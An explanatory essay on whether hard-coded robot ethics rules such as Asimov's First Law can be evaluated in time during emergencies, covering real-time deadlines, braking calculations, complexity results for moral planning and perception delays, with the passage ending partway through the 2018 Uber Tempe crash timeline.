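# Whether hard-coded robot rules can run fast enough for the value judgements they demand

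## The objection that rules are too slow, and how much time a robot has

A hard-coded rule is an instruction of the form "in situation X, do (or never do) Y". People write it before the robot goes into use, and the robot does not change it by learning. Many ordinary machines follow such rules. A lift stays put while its door is open, and a factory robot stops when someone opens the gate of its cage. Writers on robot ethics have also discussed more ambitious rules, such as "do not harm a human". To follow one of those, a robot has to make value judgements, which are decisions about which outcome is better or whose claim has priority.

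One objection to hard-coded rules is that they are too slow for emergencies. A robot would have to work out what counts as harm, whose harm matters more and what will follow from each action, and the accident would happen before it had an answer. On this view, control by hard-coded rules must fail exactly when people need it most. The objection combines a claim about ethics with a claim about speed, and simple arithmetic can check much of the claim about speed.

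### Where Asimov's First Law calls for a judgement

The best-known rules for robots are the Three Laws of Robotics, which the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov worked out in 1940 with the editor John W. Campbell. All three first appeared together in the 1942 story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure people, and also forbids it to let anyone come to harm through inaction. The Second requires it to do what people tell it unless their orders conflict with the First. The Third requires it to keep itself from being destroyed, as long as this conflicts with neither of the others.

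The ranking of the laws settles conflicts between them, but not conflicts within the First Law, which require most of the judgement. A robot applying that law must first decide what counts as "harm". *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) quotes the philosopher Derek Leben, who asks whether an insult, a lie or a trespass qualifies. He also asks how likely harm must be before the rule applies, since nearly every action could hurt somebody. Without such a threshold, Leben argues, a robot would be "unable to perform even the most basic of tasks".

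The inaction clause makes this worse. A robot that only had to avoid causing injury could often comply by standing still. If it must also prevent harm, it has to compare standing still with its other options, because people can be hurt while it does nothing.

Clarke's two-part *IEEE Computer* article, *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), takes a short example from Asimov's first robot story. A tractor is about to run down a girl called Gloria. Her robot, Robbie, snatches her up without slowing and knocks the breath out of her. Read literally, the First Law forbids both courses open to him, because Gloria gets hurt either way. Robbie has to see the child and the tractor, predict where both will be a moment later, notice that grabbing her will also hurt her, and then judge that it is better for her to be winded than killed. Only the last step is a value judgement, and it is a very easy one.

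In Clarke's harder case, a robot must weigh a high probability of a small injury to one person against a low probability of a serious injury to another. The First Law provides no way to compare the two, and Clarke finds that Asimov's stories handle such trade-offs inconsistently.

A rule such as "if an obstacle ahead is closer than the stopping distance, brake fully" also rests on a value judgement, since hard braking can injure passengers and somebody decided that the risk was worth taking. But an engineer made that judgement at *design time*, before the robot went into service, and had weeks to think about it. The objection applies only to judgements a robot makes at *run time*, while acting, as Robbie did.

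### The objection in premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. In some emergencies, only a very short time remains in which any action can still change the outcome.
2. To apply a rule such as the First Law in these emergencies, the robot must make a value judgement.
3. Making that judgement takes longer than the time that remains.
4. So the robot either acts too late or acts without the judgement, and in both cases the rule has failed to control it.

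Clarke comes closest in print to arguing that rules are too slow. He observes that even a robot needs a finite time to decide, and asks whether it should protect a person in danger at once, by "instinct", or pause to analyse the data. If it pauses, it might find a better plan or discover that other people are in greater danger, but it might also end up in what he calls "paralysis by analysis". Clarke concludes that no set of rules can reliably constrain robots, but time is only one of his many reasons, which include vague words, contradictory orders and the difficulty of auditing a robot's programming. He never argues that a shortage of time would be enough by itself to make rules fail.

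Asimov raised this objection earlier, in a 1974 story that Clarke quotes. A character explains that robots do not weigh people's talent or usefulness to society when choosing whom to save, because doing so would "delay decision to the point where the robot is effectively immobilized". The robots go by the number of people instead, so the story also includes a remedy, which is to replace a judgement that is too slow with a cruder one.

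Later researchers treat speed as a requirement for the machine more than as a reason to reject rules. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) surveyed the few systems that reason explicitly about ethical concepts. They concluded that such reasoning must often be both complex and done in real time, and that most of the systems had compromised on real-time performance. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) gives the example of a self-driving ambulance, which must make ethical decisions efficiently as well as competently.

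*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) goes further and includes timeliness in its definition of a moral agent, which must decide consistently, in all circumstances and "within the required time constraints". One of its examples is a drone whose controller must quickly reassess a changed situation. But the paper argues against machines that acquire their ethics "bottom-up", from cases and experience. That approach is nearly the opposite of hard-coding rules, which suggests that the difficulty, if it is one, applies to judging under time pressure in general.

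The most recent related argument is more general still. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) describes moral problems by their breadth, meaning how many beings count, and their depth, meaning how much inference it takes to work out how those beings affect one another. An agent with limited resources has to trade one off against the other, so a robot with a fixed time budget would have to choose between considering many people shallowly and a few people thoroughly. Kanwal and colleagues treat the familiar ethical theories, including rule-based ones, as strategies that are each efficient under some level of demand, and they do not conclude that rules fail.

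None of these works gives a robot only microseconds to weigh one life against another. That version of the objection seems to have no identifiable author, and it is best treated as an informal exaggeration of Clarke's worry. Speed is not a standard complaint about Asimov's laws either. Singer (2009), in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, objects that the laws are a plot device, that nobody knows how to program them, and that armies pay for robots that do the reverse of what the laws require, but he does not mention time.

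The argument also needs two premises that its proponents tend to leave out. The first is that the robot cannot make the judgement until the emergency has begun. If its designers can settle the matter beforehand, premise 3 compares the wrong quantities. The second is that the robot has no acceptable *fallback action*, something safe enough to do when no better decision is ready, such as braking. Unless both premises hold, the argument shows at most that the robot will sometimes do less well than it would have done with more time. That is true of every agent, including human drivers, and is much weaker than the claim that rules cannot control robots.

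### Slow to execute, or slow to judge

"Rules are too slow" can mean two quite different things, and the objection borrows plausibility from running them together.

On the *execution reading*, the slow part is running the rule: checking whether its conditions hold and issuing the command. Here the numbers are not close. A 3 GHz processor goes through 3 billion clock cycles a second, or 3,000 in a microsecond. Comparing two numbers that are already inside the processor takes about one cycle. Suppose a robot has a rulebook of 1,000 rules with ten conditions each, checks every condition every time, and spends ten cycles on each check to allow for overheads. That makes 100,000 cycles, or about 33 microseconds. Even a cheap 100 MHz microcontroller would finish in a millisecond. (Fetching a number from main memory can cost a few hundred cycles, so a badly organised program would be slower. The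 conclusion survives.)

On the *judgement reading*, the slow part is whatever the robot must do before the rule has anything definite to compare. A robot can check whether a gate is open by reading the voltage on a wire, but no such voltage shows whether an action will harm a human. To apply even a one-line rule about harm, someone or something must first identify people in camera images, predict their movements, and estimate how serious any resulting injuries would be.

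On this reading, a faster processor may not make the robot fast enough, because the number of possible consequences can grow faster than any hardware improves. Weld and Etzioni (1994) raised this concern in *The First Law of Robotics*, asking how a software agent could avoid harm in a "computationally tractable manner", meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

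The two readings have opposite consequences for design. If execution were slow, the fix would be better hardware and fewer rules. But if judgement is slow, rules that need no judgement at run time are among the fastest controllers available. In Robohub's *Beyond Asimov* (2016), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers recommends simple rules for moments that leave no time to deliberate.

### What counts as being in time

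Engineers who build time-critical systems have a vocabulary for all this. The *deadline* is the latest moment at which a decision can still change the outcome. *Latency* is the time from an event in the world to the robot's response, and engineers also use the word for the share that a single step takes up. For a robot the shares add up roughly as follows, with D for the time between the event and the deadline:

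t(sense) + t(recognise) + t(evaluate) + t(act) ≤ D

The objection is about t(evaluate), the time the robot takes to apply the rule and make any judgement the rule calls for. The other terms use up the same limited time, so a robot with a slow camera or slow brakes can miss its deadline even if evaluation is instantaneous.

Real-time systems are classified by what happens when they miss a deadline. In a *hard* real-time system, such as a heart pacemaker or a car's engine controller, a single miss counts as a failure of the whole system. In a *soft* real-time system, a late result gradually becomes less useful. For example, a late frame of live video causes a glitch but doesn't stop the broadcast. Some engineers add a *firm* category in between, where a late result is useless but an occasional miss is tolerable.

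A real-time program has to finish by a deadline, but it need not be fast. A chess program playing against a tournament clock has a deadline even if it takes minutes to choose a move, whereas a supercomputer running a climate model is extremely fast and has none. A hard real-time system needs a guarantee that it will meet its deadlines, and that guarantee depends on the *worst-case execution time*, the longest the program can take on any input its designers permit.

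A fast average response time does not guarantee that a robot will always decide in time. A moral reasoner that averages 2 milliseconds might still need 2 seconds for one scene in a million. At 100 decisions a second, the robot would meet such a scene about once every 2 hours and 47 minutes. The slow scenes would tend to be emergencies, with many people, ambiguous circumstances and no good option.

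The strongest point in the objection's favour is that an engineer can calculate the worst-case running time of a fixed list of comparisons, but not of an open-ended judgement about harm. To make that calculation possible, somebody has to limit how many people, actions and consequences the robot will consider, and each limit takes the robot further from the rule as written.

Fox also imagines a ChatGPT that needs a year to answer each query. People would think it less intelligent, even if its answers were just as good. Fox conjectures that intelligence depends partly on running time, so two programs that give identical answers can differ in whether they qualify as intelligent. Speed more clearly matters for a robot in traffic, because even a perfect answer is useless after a collision.

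### From microseconds to seconds

The table lists some common time scales, with the distance a car covers at a steady 50 km/h and the number of cycles a 3 GHz processor completes in each. The times are typical orders of magnitude from general engineering practice, and individual products vary. The distances and cycle counts are calculated from these times.

| Process | Typical time | Distance at 50 km/h | Cycles at 3 GHz |
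|---|---|---|---|
| Shutting off a short-circuited power transistor | up to about 10 µs | 0.14 mm | 30,000 |
| Motor current loop, one cycle | 50–100 µs | 0.7–1.4 mm | 150,000–300,000 |
| Robot arm control loop, one cycle | 1–8 ms | 1.4–11 cm | 3–24 million |
| Airbag trigger, from first contact to decision | 10–30 ms | 14–42 cm | 30–90 million |
| Camera frame, at 60 to 30 frames a second | 17–33 ms | 23–46 cm | 50–100 million |
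| Build-up of hydraulic brake pressure | 100–300 ms | 1.4–4.2 m | 300–900 million |
| Human driver's reaction before braking | 0.7–1.5 s | 10–21 m | 2–4.5 billion |

A motor current loop is the innermost layer of a robot's control. Thousands of times a second, it measures the current in a motor's windings and corrects the voltage. The arm's control loop sits above it and updates the position or force of each joint.

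The camera row matters most for the objection. A robot that relies on an ordinary camera gets new information about the people around it only once every 17 to 33 milliseconds. Even a decision it makes about them within a microsecond is based on information that is already thousands of microseconds old.

### A car at 50 km/h

At 50 km/h, a car travels 13.9 metres a second. In one microsecond it moves 14 micrometres, a fraction of the width of a human hair. In a millisecond it moves 1.4 centimetres, and in 100 milliseconds 1.4 metres.

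Suppose that a pedestrian steps into the road 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 13.9 metres per second. On a dry road the car can brake at about 8 metres per second squared, so it needs v²/2a = 13.9²/16, or roughly 12.1 metres, to stop. That leaves 7.9 metres, which the car covers in 0.57 seconds. Brake pressure takes 0.2 seconds to build. If we treat the brakes as useless until then, which is a little pessimistic, the car has about 370 milliseconds to detect the pedestrian, decide and send the command. That deadline amounts to eleven camera frames, or 1.1 billion processor cycles. A human driver with a reaction time of 0.7 seconds would not stop in time.

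The deadline shrinks quickly when the pedestrian appears closer to the car. At 15 metres, only about 12 milliseconds remain, less than one camera frame. Below roughly 14.8 metres, no controller can stop the car before it reaches the pedestrian.

Strictly speaking, there is a microsecond emergency somewhere in between. The pedestrian would have to appear inside a band of road 14 micrometres deep for the car's last chance to act to come within one microsecond. Automotive sensors measure distance to within centimetres at best, so the car could never tell that the pedestrian was in that band.

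Even when the car can no longer stop in time, its impact speed rises only gradually with further delay. With 8 metres of full braking left before the pedestrian, it hits at about 29 km/h. If it starts braking 100 milliseconds later, it hits at about 34 km/h, a difference that may well affect the pedestrian's injuries. A delay of one microsecond raises the impact speed by about 0.00005 km/h.

Braking in a straight line rarely requires ranking one person's safety above another's at run time, but swerving can if there is a cyclist in the next lane. If recognising the scene takes 100 of the car's 370 milliseconds, it has 270 milliseconds left to decide between braking and swerving. The objection succeeds in this case only if the judgement takes longer than that and plain braking is unacceptable as a fallback.

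Many robots have far more time. An arm moving at 25 centimetres a second, a common speed limit near people, travels 2.5 centimetres in 100 milliseconds. Dennis and Fisher note that a system mediating between a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver has more time to reason than one that must prevent a collision, and that a system advising a committee would have minutes.

The deadlines that fall in microseconds are those of power electronics and motor currents. Controllers routinely meet them with fixed rules, regulating current and voltage without having to weigh people's interests against each other. Airbags work in milliseconds and do involve a value judgement, because a deploying airbag can injure people, but engineers make that judgement when they set the trigger threshold. In emergencies where a moving robot might have to weigh one person against another, it usually has between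 a tenth of a second and a few seconds. That is ample time to execute a rule, but whether it is enough for the judgement depends on how many steps the judgement takes in the worst case.

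## What it costs in theory to evaluate a moral rule

Computer scientists compare decision methods by counting steps instead of seconds, because the number of steps stays the same when the hardware improves. They care most about how fast the count grows as the problem gets bigger.

A care robot that finds a patient unconscious in a smoky room can open the window, shut off the oxygen supply, drag the patient to the door and call for help. It can check each action against a forbidden list once, so n actions take n checks. But the actions affect one another, since opening the window might clear the smoke or might feed the fire. To be sure of finding the best combination, the robot may have to consider every one. There are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations (leaving out "do nothing"), which makes 15 for four actions, or 64 if the order matters too.

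Fifteen is nothing for a computer, but the number doubles with every action added. At a billion checks a second, which is generous, the times are:

| Possible actions | Checking a forbidden list | Checking every combination |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 nanoseconds | 1 microsecond |
| 20 | 20 nanoseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 30 | 30 nanoseconds | 1.1 seconds |
| 40 | 40 nanoseconds | 18 minutes |
| 50 | 50 nanoseconds | 13 days |
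| 60 | 60 nanoseconds | 36.5 years |

If order matters, 20 actions already take about 210 years. A computer a thousand times faster would cope with only ten more actions in the unordered case, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. (The philosopher Jakob Stenseke explains the same growth with a salad bar in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, but gives 37 billion years for 60 ingredients at a billion tastings a second. That figure fits one tasting a second.)

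Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems into classes by this kind of growth. The class *P* contains the problems that a computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps, such as n or n². Checking the forbidden list is in P. *NP* contains the problems where a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Does some combination of these actions save the patient without injuring anyone?" is in NP because a computer can quickly test any proposed combination. *co-NP* contains the problems where a "no" has such a proof. "Does every combination injure someone?" is in co-NP because one harmless combination proves the answer is "no".

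*PSPACE* is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether any sequence of actions, of any length and with repeats allowed, would save the patient. The shortest such sequence may be exponentially long, so there may be no short proof to check.

A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Every known method for the complete problems of NP, co-NP and PSPACE takes more than polynomial time on its worst inputs. Nearly all computer scientists believe these problems lie outside P, but nobody has proved it.

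### When a rule takes a single step

A hard-coded rule can be cheaper still. Stenseke argues in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* that a robot with rules of the form "in situation X, do Y" could act morally in *constant time*, meaning a number of steps that does not grow at all, if two conditions hold:

- (a) the situation really is X;
- (b) Y is the right response in every instance of X.

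The robot also needs a stored rule for every situation it might meet, which moves some of the cost from time to memory.

Stenseke considers both conditions immensely hard to satisfy. Condition (a) assumes that the robot knows its surroundings perfectly, which is realistic when it has to detect an open gate but not when it has to detect a person in danger.

Condition (b) is a problem even for a robot with perfect senses. The earlier rule about braking fully for an obstacle within the stopping distance is wrong if the obstacle is a plastic bag and a lorry is following closely, or if the car would stop on a level crossing. If 20 yes-or-no facts about the scene could matter and the rule mentions none of them, a single X covers 2²⁰ situations, just over a million, and Y has to be right in all of them. The designers must either show that the omitted facts make no difference or narrow X until that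 is true.

Human laws have similar gaps. Stenseke notes that legislators often leave laws vague on purpose so that courts can work out the meaning as new cases arise. This doesn't help a car that has to brake within half a second, because it must act before a court could interpret the rule.

The difficulty also depends on the robot's job. "Do not harm others" translates fairly easily into avoiding collisions for a self-driving car, but it has no such translation for a social robot in a classroom, which could do harm in a practically unlimited number of ways.

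Stenseke and Balkenius (2022), in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, measured how much a stored rule can save when both conditions hold. They simulated ten situations, each with several possible actions whose consequences had values between −40 and +40, and counted the steps that three algorithms took per decision. One algorithm tried every action and from then on compared all the recorded values each time the situation came up. Another did the same but saved the winner as a rule, and it reached the same values with a twentieth of the steps. (The remaining one accepted the first action with a good enough value. It was faster than full comparison but settled for worse results.)

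Their simulation satisfies (a) and (b) by construction. The algorithms receive each situation correctly labelled, and an action always has the same value in a given situation. They also learned by trial and error, which the two researchers recommend only where no action has a devastating consequence. So the experiment shows how little computation a rule takes once somebody has the right answer, but not how a robot in traffic could safely find that answer.

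Stenseke separates the time needed to apply the Golden Rule, "treat others as you would like them to treat you", from the knowledge it requires. If a robot checks each action against its own preferences, the number of steps is the number of actions times the number of preferences. This takes little computation but is crude, since a judge who would hate to go to prison could never send anyone there. Checking against everyone else's preferences multiplies the number of steps by the number of people. With 20 actions, 10 preferences and 50 people, that makes 10,000 comparisons, or about 33 microseconds on a 3 GHz processor at ten cycles each. That is fast enough, but the robot would also have to know how each action affects the preferences of 50 people, which is the obstacle.

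### Judging a whole plan

If condition (b) fails, the robot has to consider the consequences of its actions as well as the rule. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) proved in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* that the amount of computation this takes depends heavily on the moral principle. They studied automated planning, in which a program looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and analysed how hard it is to decide whether a finished plan is morally permissible.

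In their model, a situation is a list of facts, such as the position of a lever, and each action changes some of the facts. The designers attach a number to every action and fact, negative for bad ones. The trolley problem illustrates this. A runaway tram is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Each survivor counts +1 and each death −1, so pulling the lever scores 5 − 1 = 4 and doing nothing scores 1 − 5 = −4. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a large man into the tram's path, and the push itself counts −1.

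Under act-based duty rules (deontology), a plan is permissible if none of its actions has a negative value. A program can check this by reading the plan once, so the time needed grows in proportion to the plan's length.

Harm avoidance is almost as simple to state, but checking it can take a lot of computation. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) expresses it in a one-line formula: if a fact at the end of the plan is bad, the plan must not have caused it. Lindner and colleagues count a harm as caused by the plan if the robot could have avoided it by skipping some part of the plan, which may be several steps. Suppose a robot switches on two heaters in a nursery, and either one alone would overheat the room. The room would still overheat if the robot skipped just one heater, so the program has to test skipping both to find that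 the plan caused the harm. In general, it may have to test every subset of the plan's steps, and a plan with n steps has 2ⁿ subsets.

Lindner and colleagues proved that judging a plan under harm avoidance is co-NP-complete, so no fast method works in every case unless P equals NP. Their proof translates a standard hard problem, deciding whether a logical formula can be true, into a plan. Each variable in the formula becomes a step, and skipping the step sets the variable to false. The harm is avoidable exactly if some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula.

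The difficulty comes from judging whole plans. In *Moral Planning*, a student project at the same university, Benninger (2018) notes that do-no-harm principles usually cover only the consequences of one action at a time. Judging a single action requires comparing only two outcomes, one with the action and one without it.

Utilitarianism is even harder to evaluate. A plan is permissible only if no reachable state is better than the one the plan ends in, so the program must consider everything the robot could have done instead. This makes the problem PSPACE-complete. The paper also covers the doctrine of double effect, which allows some harm as a side effect but never as a means to the goal.

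| Principle | Pull the lever? | Push the man? | Cost of judging a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act-based duty | permitted | forbidden | linear time |
| Do no harm | forbidden | forbidden | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | permitted | forbidden | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarianism | permitted | permitted | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimov's First Law | forbidden | forbidden | PSPACE-complete |

A longer version of the paper appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2020, and Stenseke and Balkenius cite it for the same contrast between duty rules and utilitarianism.

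Duty rules need little computation partly because the model's input already includes the number that marks pushing as wrong. Somebody has made that judgement before the program starts.

### Why Asimov's First Law is one of the expensive ones

The First Law's inaction clause makes it far harder to evaluate than a duty rule, although the law is worded like one, as a short and absolute prohibition. In the formal version by Lindner and colleagues, a plan is permissible only if no alternative plan would have prevented any of the harms that exist at the end.

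Under plain harm avoidance, a program can approve doing nothing without any search, but the First Law requires it to solve a planning problem first, to establish that the robot could not have prevented the harm. The proof that the First Law is PSPACE-complete uses the empty plan, so the hard case is deciding whether the robot may do nothing.

This matters for the objection about speed because it affects what a robot can do when it runs out of time. Under a do-no-harm rule it can stop, knowing that this complies, but under the First Law it can't be sure that stopping complies, and finding out might take longer than the original decision.

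Like the law as written in Robbie's case, the formal version can forbid every option, so a robot could finish the calculation in time and still have no answer. This happens because the formal version considers each harm separately. In the trolley problem, it forbids pulling the lever because the one man could have lived, and it forbids leaving the lever alone because the five could have lived.

PSPACE-completeness is less of an obstacle for robots than it sounds. In the same formalism, deciding whether any plan reaches an ordinary goal, such as fetching a cup, is also PSPACE-complete. A robot that plans its own actions therefore faces a problem of this class even without moral rules. Planning programs can often solve these problems because the ones people give them are usually much easier than the worst cases.

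The model also treats every action's effects as known, whereas a real robot has only probabilities. The usual tool for reasoning about those is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events influence which others. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* reports that calculating an exact probability in an arbitrary network is NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP), and so is approximating one with guaranteed accuracy. But the time needed depends on the shape of the network. In a chain, where each event depends only on the one before it, the time grows in proportion to the number of events.

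### Are duties cheap after all?

Studies disagree on whether duty rules take less computation than weighing consequences. Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, defined a condition that an action must satisfy under each of three ethical positions and analysed the time needed to check it. Hedonism took the least time, while consequentialism (judging actions by their results) and deontology (judging them by duty rules) fell into equivalent complexity classes. According to Stenseke and Balkenius, both took exponential time in the worst case. They say this conflicts with the linear time that Lindner and colleagues found, and conclude that the complexity of ethics is still poorly understood.

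The two results are probably compatible, because the amount of computation depends on what the program receives as input. Checking a duty takes a single lookup if every action is already labelled as wrong or not wrong, but the robot still needs the search if it has to derive the label from a general principle.

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, makes that derivation precise. Its standard form adds an operator O to ordinary logic, where "O p" means that p is obligatory. An action is permitted if refraining from it isn't obligatory. Logicians interpret "O p" as "p is true in every ideal world". To test whether a set of norms is consistent, a program tries to construct a collection of ideal worlds in which all of them hold. Norms about other norms require further worlds attached to the first ones, and the collection can grow exponentially. The test is PSPACE-complete, a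 textbook result that goes back to the 1970s.

Designers can avoid most of this difficulty by restricting the form of the norms. If they limit how deeply obligations nest, the test becomes NP-complete, as it is for ordinary logic without obligations. If every norm has the form "if A and B, then C must happen", where A, B and C are simple statements without "not" or "or", a program can work out everything that follows in linear time. Many hard-coded rules have this form or one close to it.

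Robbie could save Gloria only by hurting her, so his two duties under the First Law contradict each other in standard deontic logic. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, including a duty to walk away. Faster logic would not resolve such a dilemma, because somebody still has to make the value judgement about which duty gives way.

### Arguments from the halting problem

Some writers go further and argue that certain moral questions are *undecidable*, meaning that no program can answer all of them correctly, however long it runs. The classic undecidable problem is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can take any other program with its input and always predict correctly whether it will stop. If such a predictor existed, a program could run it on its own code and then do the opposite of what it predicted, making the prediction wrong.

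*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* applies this to a military drone committed to destroying military targets, minimising collateral damage and respecting international law. After the drone locks onto an enemy base, civilians gather there, apparently as human shields, so it must decide again whether to strike. If its calculation never ends, it carries on with its previous decision and kills the civilians without having chosen to. The essay then imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" that would certify in advance that the drone always reaches a decision, and argues that Turing's theorem makes such a machine impossible.

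The argument has a gap, because Turing's theorem rules out only a single checker that can tell whether any possible program stops. Engineers can still prove that a particular program always stops, and for many programs this is easy. A program that goes once through a fixed list of 1,000 rules, with a bounded amount of work on each, must stop. The essay's reply is, in effect, that nobody can inspect what a machine has learned from data. That may be true, but opacity is different from undecidability, and even an opaque program can have a fixed number of steps.

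A separate timer can prevent endless calculation by interrupting the drone's reasoning after 200 milliseconds and triggering a fallback action. This guarantees a decision, though not necessarily a good one. The civilians in the example die because the drone continues the strike by default. If it aborted by default, the same endless calculation would spare them.

The essay also holds machines to a standard that it doesn't apply to people. It assumes that a human operator "would always decide on a new action", although people freeze in emergencies too. It doesn't settle whether its argument against learned ethics also applies to machines with written rules, though it grants that such machines might be more predictable.

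In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) construct a variant of the trolley problem, which they admit is artificial, where one of two choices is clearly better but no algorithm can always find out which. An example could be a lever that a robot should pull only if some computer program will eventually stop. Choosing a better program for the robot would not remove the difficulty, because the undecidable problem is part of the situation itself.

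But emergencies have deadlines. If the tram arrives in ten seconds, usually only the events of those ten seconds and shortly afterwards matter. Whether a program will stop within ten seconds is decidable, because one can run it for ten seconds and see. The robot may still get the answer too late to use it, but the problem is then an ordinary shortage of time rather than undecidability.

A related argument concerns certifying machines before use. Fox discusses a 2021 paper in which Alfonseca and colleagues argued that no general method can decide whether an intelligent machine is under control, because such a method would also solve the halting problem. Arguments of this type often rely on Rice's theorem, under which every non-trivial property of a program's input-output behaviour is undecidable. Fox finds that the theorem does not in general settle whether a machine has a trait such as being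 moral. For instance, it doesn't cover traits that depend partly on running time, as Fox conjectures intelligence does. Certifying a machine as moral may still be impossible, but that doesn't follow automatically from the theorem. Even if no general test exists, a robot with a particular set of rules can still run them on time.

### Hard in general, small in practice

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, and the results support him if "perfect" means finding the best answer to every problem of any size. But an emergency is one problem of a particular size, and the name of a complexity class doesn't show whether a robot will decide within 270 milliseconds. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* acknowledges that intractability is no major concern if the input is guaranteed to stay small. Conversely, a method that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as tractable but would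 take about 10³⁰ steps even for n = 2.

The deadline here is the time left for the judgement in the earlier example of a car and a pedestrian. Suppose the car has five possible manoeuvres and there are ten road users nearby, each of whom might move in three different ways. Considering every joint future takes 3¹⁰ evaluations for each manoeuvre, or 295,245 altogether. At 1,000 cycles per evaluation, a 3 GHz processor takes 98 milliseconds, well within the deadline. An eleventh road user increases the time to 295 milliseconds, which is too long.

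So the reply to the theoretical results holds only up to a problem size that somebody has to set. The designers could cap the list at ten people or score each road user separately. Separate scoring takes only 150 evaluations for ten people, about 50 microseconds, but it misses interactions such as a cyclist swerving to avoid a pedestrian. Deciding which people the car may leave out, or which interactions it may ignore, is a value judgement, and the designers can make it long before the emergency.

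Stenseke and Balkenius suggest that a self-driving car with specialised sensors and extensive training might need only trivial computation at run time to handle a collision dilemma. Much of the work would then be sensing and training. The 98 milliseconds in the example likewise start once the car has a correct list of ten road users and their likely movements.

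## Recognising the situation before a rule can apply

Before a car can apply any rule about road users, its software has to identify them from raw sensor signals. The rule "Brake for a pedestrian in your path" refers to pedestrians and paths, but the sensors deliver only distances, brightness values and radio echoes. Checking condition (a), that the situation is X, therefore depends on software that runs before the rule does, and its output can be late, wrong or both.

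### From a sensor signal to the word "pedestrian"

Recognising a situation usually takes four steps. *Detection* separates an object from the road and the buildings behind it. *Classification* gives the object a label such as "pedestrian" or "vehicle". *Tracking* links it to earlier sightings, which gives its speed and heading. *Prediction* uses the label and the track to estimate where the object will be over the next few seconds.

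The table gives typical times for a car that relies on lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The times are order-of-magnitude estimates from general engineering practice and vary with the sensors and the computer.

| Step | What it produces | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| One lidar sweep | a cloud of distance measurements | 50–100 ms |
| Detection and classification | "an object here, probably a pedestrian" | 10–50 ms |
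| Tracking | "the same object as before, moving at 1.4 m/s" | a few ms of computing, but at least two sweeps |
| Prediction | likely positions over the next few seconds | 10–50 ms |

With two sweeps, the whole chain takes roughly 120 to 300 milliseconds. If recognition takes 300 of the 370 milliseconds in the earlier braking example, only 70 remain for the decision, which is less than the 98 milliseconds the car needed to compare every joint future of ten road users. So slow recognition strengthens the objection about speed.

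Some rules need only part of the chain. A car can brake for any solid object within its stopping distance as soon as it detects the object, without identifying it. But a rule about a pedestrian who is about to step off the kerb needs all four steps.

An early mistake in recognition also leads to errors in later steps. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a test car whose software predicted an object's path partly from the typical goal of objects with the same label. The software predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, but it assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as standing still.

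### Waiting for certainty

Classification software usually produces a probability, such as a 70% chance that an object is a pedestrian. Somebody has to choose how high that probability must be before the car brakes.

Suppose that failing to brake for a real pedestrian does harm M, and braking hard for nothing does harm F. If p is the probability that the pedestrian is real, braking does less expected harm when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

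p > F / (F + M)

If failing to brake for a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as braking needlessly, the car should brake when the probability that a pedestrian is in its path reaches about 0.1%. If it is only 20 times as bad, the threshold rises to about 4.8%. The software can estimate the probability, but no sensor measures how many needless emergency stops are as bad as one injured pedestrian. That ratio is a value judgement about whose safety comes first, because a miss harms the pedestrian, while a false alarm harms the passengers and whoever is driving behind.

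False alarms are a problem because cars make decisions so often. A car that checks for emergencies ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. With one false alarm per million checks, it would brake hard for no reason about once every 28 hours of driving.

The car can also wait for more data, an option the formula leaves out. Acting only when three lidar sweeps in a row agree would remove most random errors. At ten sweeps a second, this takes an extra 200 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. Waiting doesn't help with errors that persist from one sweep to the next, such as mistaking a cloud of steam for a solid object.

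Once designers have chosen a threshold and a waiting time, the car can apply them with a couple of comparisons. The value judgement therefore takes almost no time on the road, but people can still die if the designers chose badly.

### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. According to the NTSB, full braking could have stopped the car from that speed in 2.1 seconds.

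Over the next 4.4 seconds, the software kept changing its label for her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and other | alternately along the neighbouring lane and standing still |
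| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, directly in its way |

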